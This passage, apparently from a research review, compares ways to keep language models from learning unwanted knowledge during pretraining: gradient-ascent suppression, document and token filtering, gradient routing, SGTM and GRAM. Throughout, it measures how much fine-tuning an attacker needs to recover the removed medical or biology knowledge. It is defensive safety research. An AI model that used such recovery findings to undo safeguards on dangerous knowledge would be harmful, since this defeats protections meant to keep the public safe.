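Glarou and Jaggi suggest that, early in pretraining, the features behind medical predictions may not yet be distinct from those behind everything else. Gradient ascent would then disrupt shared features instead of specifically medical ones. Larger models might develop distinct features sooner, which would make early suppression work better in them. Glarou and Jaggi didn't examine the features, so this explanation is untested. It also doesn't fit the biology scores neatly. If early ascent mainly disrupts shared features, it should harm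 biology more than late ascent does, but at every model size biology suffered less with an immediate start than with a late one. Later training may have repaired the early damage.

Repair by later ordinary training might account for the whole pattern. A late start puts all the ascent steps into the last 40 per cent of pretraining, which leaves less ordinary training to undo them, so both the resistance and the biology damage would survive better. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which makes late ascent steps smaller. At 521 million parameters, the late run's ascent steps add up to only about a quarter of the distance of the early run's, yet the resulting model is harder to fine-tune. One could test the repair explanation by suppressing the unwanted knowledge only in the middle of pretraining and measuring how much resistance remains at the end.

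Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied the timing of a different kind of intervention. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. After 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, they introduced rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and, in some runs, tags marking harmful text. They trained other models only on safe text.

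With ordinary sampling, starting 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining gave the safest base models, and starting at about 20 per cent gave the safest models after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Starting immediately worked best with SafeBeam, which generates text by discarding continuations likely to lead to the harmful tag. These results are more mixed than Glarou and Jaggi's summary that earlier introduction generally improves robustness to later fine-tuning.

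Sam and colleagues also hypothesise that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge first. Their results only weakly support starting suppression late, because they taught safer behaviour with additional data instead of training against a subject, and the models that started earlier saw more of that data. Their fine-tuning test also didn't try to teach the model anything harmful.

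### Suppression without a filter

Even the late-start models trained on filtered text from the beginning. In a separate experiment at 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi left the medical documents in the corpus and began suppression 60 per cent of the way through training. The model became harder to fine-tune on medicine, so suppression has some effect without a filter. But combining it with filtering gave a substantially better trade-off between general loss and the difficulty of recovering medical knowledge.

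Without a filter, ordinary steps train the model on the same set of documents that ascent steps train it against. An ordinary step on the sentence about heparin raises the probability of "protamine", and an ascent step lowers it again. The forget set makes up 5 per cent of the corpus, so the model learns from about one full batch of those documents in the 20 ordinary steps between ascent steps, then takes one step against another batch from the same set. Part of the ascent therefore only cancels what the model has just learned. The developer can compensate with a higher strength, but larger ascent steps also do more damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

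The ordinary training steps also build the features that a model needs to predict "protamine". The model might keep those features and learn only to make the prediction worse, which is also the weakness of post-hoc unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that filtering matters more at scale, because a larger model may have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and retain medical knowledge despite suppression. They tested suppression without filtering only at their smallest model size.

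An imperfect filter creates a milder version of the same conflict. The cut-off that best balanced the classifier's false positives and false negatives would have left 15 per cent of medical documents in the corpus, compared with about 1 per cent under the looser cut-off actually used.

### Whole documents or medical words

A medical article also contains a lot of ordinary English, so it seems wasteful to train against every word. Glarou and Jaggi tried restricting ascent to the tokens that a small classifier marked as medical, and then to the 20 per cent with the highest medical scores. These are the results at 113 million parameters, where a lower ratio of bioRxiv damage to PubMed damage again means more selective suppression:

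| Ascent applies to | Biology damage ÷ medical damage, Muon | Recovery cost, Muon | Biology damage ÷ medical damage, AdamW | Recovery cost, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.11 | 3.05× | 1.08 | 2.00× |
| Tokens marked medical | 1.12 | 2.94× | 1.03 | 1.96× |
| Highest-scoring 20% of tokens | 1.04 | 2.43× | 1.01 | 1.81× |

Suppressing fewer tokens usually reduces the damage to biology somewhat, but even the strictest version raised the biology loss slightly more than the medical loss. With Muon, that version also lost about 30 per cent of the resistance to fine-tuning that whole-document suppression added to filtering. For a developer mainly concerned about fine-tuning, suppressing whole documents looks like the better choice at this model size.

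Glarou and Jaggi think that mistakes in the token labels may explain part of the lost resistance. Their measure of recovery could also favour whole-document suppression, because the PubMed loss covers ordinary English as well as medical terms, and whole-document suppression targets both. Some of its advantage may therefore come from making the model worse at the style of medical prose.

The forget set suits whole-document suppression because nearly all of its documents are medical. A larger training run would have more suppression steps, which the developer might use to cover documents that mix medicine with other subjects. Selecting individual tokens could be more useful for those documents.

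### Adding the two losses together

In all of these experiments, Glarou and Jaggi alternated ascent steps with ordinary steps, even when both kinds of step shared an optimiser history. They didn't test the more obvious implementation, which reverses the loss on flagged tokens and trains on all tokens together with one optimiser, as Fabien's formula does in the Alignment Forum thread *Could you elaborate on what you mean about unlearning techniques during pretraining?*. Their results suggest that this implementation could badly damage the model.

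Sharing an optimiser between the two losses is a greater danger than the balance between them, which need not be a problem. If 5 per cent of the tokens are flagged, the forget gradient has a relative weight of about 0.05, half its weight in most of the main runs. But for the parameter that mainly serves medicine and biology, each batch would combine an ascent gradient of 0.05 with an opposing ordinary gradient of about 0.01. The net gradient would point in the ascent direction at every step, and AdamW would scale it up to full size. Over 50 steps, the parameter could move 50 units in that direction, compared with a push of 2 and a pull back of 50 when the optimiser histories are separate. A parameter with ordinary gradients of 1 would be safe, because they would outweigh the ascent gradient by about 19 to 1. General loss could therefore stay normal even if performance on biology collapsed.

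There is some direct evidence from finished models that adding the losses does more damage than alternating them. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, combined maximum entropy with an ordinary loss on retained data and compared three ways of applying the two. Forgetting scores were similar in each case, but usefulness differed a lot:

| Test (higher is better) | Losses added together | Alternating steps, shared history | Alternating steps, separate histories |
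|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, usefulness after forgetting 1% of TOFU | 11.5 | 45.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, usefulness after forgetting 1% of TOFU | 59.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, usefulness on other real people | 24.5 | 35.2 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, average of five general tests | 44.8 | 48.0 | 41.7 |

Alternating the steps brought most of the improvement. Separate histories added little on the first three tests, and on the last they lowered the school mathematics score from 63.7 to 37.1. So separate histories aren't always better, although they helped enormously in Glarou and Jaggi's pretraining runs. The retained data may explain part of this difference. In the Llama 3 test, the ordinary steps trained the model on questions about similar people, whereas the medical filter removes a lot of biology and leaves less text to restore the model's knowledge of that subject.

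A first attempt at suppression during pretraining could therefore badly damage the model, and the developer might reasonably blame the idea instead of the optimiser. The claim that the Alignment Forum commenter half remembered may have come from such an attempt or from the unlikelihood experiments by Korbak and colleagues, but there is no known report of such an attempt to confirm this.

Besides a shared optimiser, conflict between the two gradients can cause severe damage. In *UNO*, alternating steps caused catastrophic forgetting, and changing the direction of the updates to remove the conflict prevented it, even at a high learning rate. Separate optimiser histories don't remove that conflict, and Glarou and Jaggi's models still lost some biology knowledge with them.

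## How does it compare with filtering and with confining knowledge to removable parts?

A developer who has flagged unwanted text can filter it out instead of training against it, and filtering has the best record in large models. Newer methods let the model learn from the text, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards. In the one experiment that directly compares suppression with filtering, suppression took more medical fine-tuning to undo than filtering did. Nobody has yet compared suppression with the newer methods.

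### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested document filtering at a much larger scale than anyone has tested suppression. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, about 27 times as much text as was used to train the largest suppressed model. They aimed to remove knowledge of biology that could help somebody make a weapon, and measured that knowledge with harmless proxy questions.

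Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, as about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents did. In the second stage, a small classifier is meant to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology in the remaining documents. For most of pretraining, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, in a milder version of the filter. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

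The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense or reading. They scored at chance on the proxy questions when they had to rate each answer separately instead of comparing the answers side by side. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of target text, more than ten times as much as the post-hoc defences could withstand. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

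O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering. They had a language model rewrite the target papers with false information and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material, but it had no compelling advantage over filtering alone, and the models' scores on the proxy questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about biology to exploit clues in the questions. Gradient ascent avoids that problem because it doesn't teach the model any replacement text. Still, the result suggests that extra training on top of a filter can make things worse.

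### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still resisted relearning the filtered knowledge after 305 million tokens of training, whereas Glarou and Jaggi undid filtering with 0.10 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology knowledge from models trained on Wikipedia, found a figure between these two.

| Target | Parameters | What the attacker had to recover | Tokens needed to undo filtering |
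|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,030M | The unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles | 0.10 million |
| Biology | 254M | The unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million |
| Weapons-related biology | 6,900M | Correct answers to proxy questions | More than 305 million |

Most of the difference probably comes from the tests. On PubMed, the filtered model had to close a gap of only 0.21 nats, which a little training on the style of journal articles could do. On Wikipedia, the unfiltered model had already trained on about 137 million tokens of the kind of article used in the test, and the filtered models needed nearly as much text to catch up. The attacks differed too. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that gave the fastest recovery, while O'Brien and colleagues used a single one.

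So suppression's twentyfold advantage over filtering is a multiple of a very small number. In the Wikipedia test, suppression might multiply the 85 million tokens by 20, or it might add only a couple of million, which would make little difference to an attacker.

### Leaving out single words

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens because a document about another subject can still contain a sentence about medicine. Their classifier needs the context on both sides of a word, since "virus" can mean a pathogen or a computer program, so they trained two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined activations. They labelled the classifier's training examples using the components that sparse autoencoders find in a larger model's activations. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two medical components.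 The label can then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" is flagged and not just "catheter".

One comparison of the two kinds of filtering used models of 521 million parameters and removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same increase in loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to biology. After token filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

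Token filtering did less well as a rival to suppression. Glarou and Jaggi report these losses for their largest models, in nats above the unfiltered model:

| | Document filtering | Token filtering | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| General questions | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 | +0.59 |
| Medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 | +4.09 |

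Here token filtering damaged knowledge of biology more than suppression did and removed less knowledge of medicine. The settings may partly explain this, because at this size Glarou and Jaggi hid 20 per cent of the tokens instead of 15 and used weaker suppression. At 521 million parameters, the two methods did almost the same damage to biology.

Suppression also took about nine times as much PubMed text to undo as token filtering in the largest models. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest sizes well past the point of recovery, to 8 and 16 million tokens, the suppressed and token-filtered models ended up about equally bad at medical questions. The suppressed models were still worse at these questions than the document-filtered ones. An attacker who wants medical answers rather than fluent medical prose might find token filtering as much of an obstacle as suppression.

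### What the 7,000-fold figure measures

Rathi and Radford report that token filtering slowed their largest model 7,000-fold on medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. These slowdowns measure something different from the 20-fold recovery figure, so the smaller number doesn't necessarily mean a weaker method.

The 7,000 is a compute slowdown, meaning that the filtered model used 7,000 times as much pretraining compute as an ordinary model would need to reach the same medical loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate gap in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the medical loss by 10 per cent. A factor of 7,000 is a little under four such increases, so the filtered model's loss would be about 1.5 times the unfiltered model's, say 3.75 nats instead of 2.5.

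The estimate also seems to require some extrapolation. At 20 training tokens per parameter, an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 21 million parameters, but the smallest model in the study's main range has 61 million.

The 20-fold figure, by contrast, compares a suppressed model with a filtered one and counts only fine-tuning text. An attacker doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, because the model has already learned English.

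Rathi and Radford also ran a fine-tuning attack, which shows that compute slowdown and resistance to fine-tuning are only loosely related. Undoing their stronger form of token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. Token filtering was therefore about 9 times as hard to undo as document filtering, although its compute slowdown was more than 200 times as large. The factor of 9 is the one to compare with the 20. Glarou and Jaggi found token filtering only 2.2 times as hard to undo as document filtering, possibly because their document filter was set to miss less medical text and was therefore harder to improve on.

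RMU can raise the medical loss a great deal and still be easy to undo, so a large slowdown may show only that a model predicts medical text badly. The 521-million-parameter suppressed model probably predicts PubMed articles worse than random guessing would. If so, no stage of ordinary training has a loss that high, and the model's slowdown is undefined.

### Giving the knowledge its own neurons

Filtering and suppression both treat the network as a single block. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which parts of the network learn from which text. The model makes its predictions as usual, but when the training program works backwards through the network to compute the gradients, it multiplies some of them by a mask that depends on the text. The mask is usually 0 or 1, and a 0 stops the gradient at that point.

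In their main test of unlearning, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. They first added extra neurons to some of the layers. When the model trained on selected words in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers so that the extra neurons did most of the learning. Finally, they deleted the extra neurons and trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

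The method also allows a negative learning rate for the original neurons. These neurons then take gradient-ascent steps on the forest stories while the extra neurons learn them normally, so this work is at least a partial precedent for suppression during pretraining.

Loss on the retained stories rose, and it rose more when the researchers routed more text. Deletion can also damage general performance, as a test with a 700-million-parameter model shows. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on a set of sensitive biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Thirty-two steps of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two of the biology papers to try to recover the deleted knowledge, the model was still 0.18 nats worse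 on the biology and 0.03 nats worse on web text.

The figure of 0.03 makes the method look better than it is, because it compares the model after the deletion with the same model before it, and that baseline already includes any harm the routing did during pretraining. Two papers also use a very weak attack.

### The masks, step by step

Shilov and colleagues refined this into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of every layer for the target domain. In their Wikipedia model, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. They then sort the training text into three groups, with anything the classifier is unsure about left unlabelled:

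| Text | Which part makes the prediction | Which part learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The whole network | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as retained | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | The whole network |

Suppose the unwanted knowledge is medical and the model reads the labelled sentence "The antidote to a heparin overdose is protamine." The whole network predicts the last word. The training program computes a gradient for every weight, then sets the gradients outside the removable part to zero, so only the removable part gets better at predicting "protamine". When the model reads a labelled history article, the program switches the removable part off, and the rest of the network learns to predict the text without it. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

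Confining knowledge to a removable part has an advantage over filtering when the classifier misses a medical sentence and leaves it unlabelled. By then the removable part may have learned about heparin from other documents, and with its help the network might give "protamine" a probability of 0.6. The gradient on that word's logit is then 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. In a filtered model that gives "protamine" a probability of only 0.02, the gradient would be −0.98. With the removable part in place, the rest of the network therefore has much less error to learn from. The removable neurons also respond most to text about drugs, so they receive a large share of the update.

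Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In one experiment, they routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of a model's activations. After training, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" were also strongly connected to that coordinate, although the researchers had never routed them.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge ends up outside the removable part. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, all of the unlabelled text would have leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to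 64 million parameters.

This was an easy case, because the missing labels were random and Spanish is easy to distinguish from English. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, and the removable part may not respond to those either. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic because it used Wikipedia's own imperfect topic labels. At any given general loss, the masked model was worse at biology than models trained with either a narrow filter or a broad one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The slowdown on general subjects was 5 or 6 per cent.

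Masking made the model about as hard to fine-tune as filtering did. Recovery took 92 million tokens of biology text after either masking or the broad filter, 85 million after the narrow filter, and 13 million after RMU. Part of the masked model's resistance may reflect its slightly worse general ability. When the researchers stopped training a narrowly filtered model early, at the same general loss as the masked model, the later stages of the two models' fine-tuning runs converged.

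Before measuring the loss, Shilov and colleagues train a small correction to the logits, so that a model doesn't look ignorant merely because it gives all the relevant words extremely low probabilities. Applying the same correction to a suppressed model would show how much of its extra loss on PubMed (8 to 11 nats) is superficial.

### Several removable parts in one model

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which adds one small module per subject to each layer. When the model trains on virology text, the shared weights and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the shared weights on such text only half the time. When the model trains on general text, the program occasionally switches on a random module, so that the shared weights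 learn to work with or without it.

Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering would have, and general performance stayed close to the unfiltered model's. The removal also withstood fine-tuning on about 0.5 million tokens, whereas maximum-entropy unlearning applied after training didn't. They describe this fine-tuning as a limited attack, and expect that an attacker with much more data could partly recover the knowledge even from filtered models.

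Training with four modules on children's stories reduced general ability only slightly. The finished model was as good at general stories as an ordinary model 94 per cent of the way through training, compared with 96 per cent for filtering. In a separate test, the figure stayed at about 88 per cent as the number of modules varied from 4 to 20.

GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the removed and retained subjects, measured in compute, widened. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models are still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones in absolute terms. When they removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM isolated the unwanted subjects much better than filtering did.

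Unlike suppression, modules let the developer keep a version of the same model that still has the knowledge. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations from one training run and reserve the virology version for a trusted laboratory. Before an open release, the developer would delete the modules so that attackers never get them. A suppressed model's resistance to medical fine-tuning also hinders a developer who wants a medical version.

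Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and may never use it. The experiments measured only how well the models predict text. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns medicine from it under both filtering and suppression, although suppression may counteract some of that by training against similar documents. The methods differ more when the classifier wrongly flags a document, because filtering only leaves it out, whereas suppression may train the model against it.

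The test results for Glarou and Jaggi's two cut-offs allow a rough count. Of 1,000 documents of equal length, an estimated 90 are medical. The loose cut-off catches 99 per cent of the medical documents, but only 45 per cent of what it removes is medical. The strict cut-off, which selects the forget set, catches 51 per cent of them, and 94 per cent of what it selects is medical.

| What happens to the document | Medical | Not medical |
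|---|---|---|
| The model learns from it normally | 1 | 801 |
| The filter removes it, and nothing more | 43 | 106 |
| The filter removes it and suppression trains against it | 46 | 3 |

Filtering therefore removes 109 harmless documents along with 89 medical ones. Such a poor ratio isn't unusual. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier from O'Brien's group caught 98 per cent of the material on the target subject, only 44 per cent of what it flagged was on that subject. This loss is tolerable because the corpus usually contains other documents on gardening or nutrition.

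Suppression tolerates harmless documents selected by mistake much less well than filtering does. If Glarou and Jaggi had used the loose cut-off for both purposes, more than half of the documents in the forget set would have been harmless. With the strict cut-off, only 3 of the 49 are. Those three got high medical scores, so they are probably on subjects close to medicine, which the developer most needs to protect. And because a suppression step has up to five times the learning rate of an ordinary one, suppressing a harmless document does more damage than filtering it out.

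Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their token labels and found that the first few errors weakened filtering the most. They also found that setting a weak classifier to flag more text, and removing that text, made up for its errors if the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from what remained, although the model did somewhat worse on everything. Flagging more text would ruin the forget set, so anyone who combines filtering with suppression needs a separate cut-off for each.

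Both mistakes do less harm with gradient masking. A missed medical document still partly trains the removable part, and a wrongly flagged gardening article trains only that part. Deleting the part then removes the gardening knowledge along with the medical knowledge, much as filtering would have, but the developer still has both in the full version.

The classifier's systematic errors are the most worrying. If it overlooks a whole branch of medicine, the filter leaves that branch in the corpus and the forget set contains none of it. Suppression then helps only if training against the rest of medicine carries over to the missed branch. Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the quality of their classifier, so nobody knows how quickly the benefits of suppression shrink as the labels get worse. Roland and colleagues also list non-random label errors as an open question for GRAM.

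### Comparisons nobody has made

Glarou and Jaggi compared suppression with both kinds of filtering and with post-hoc methods, but not with SGTM or GRAM, and they leave SGTM to future work. Gradient masking roughly matched filtering in other tests, which used different corpora and attacks. If it also only matched filtering in the PubMed test, it would be far easier to undo than suppression. With half of the medical documents unlabelled, it might well be harder to undo than suppression.

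They also didn't try suppression on top of token filtering, which may be the most promising combination. Token filtering would hide the medical remarks that document filtering leaves behind, and these are much of what suppression now has to work against. The two methods also seem to have different strengths, since suppression held out longest on medical prose, while token filtering caught up with it on medical questions.

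Suppression and removable parts could also be combined. The removable part would learn medicine normally while the shared weights took gradient ascent steps on the same documents, as in the version of gradient routing with a negative learning rate. If this worked, it would be harder to teach the public model medicine, and trusted users could still have a version with that knowledge. But the ascent steps could make the removable part's predictions worse, because they depend on the shared weights.
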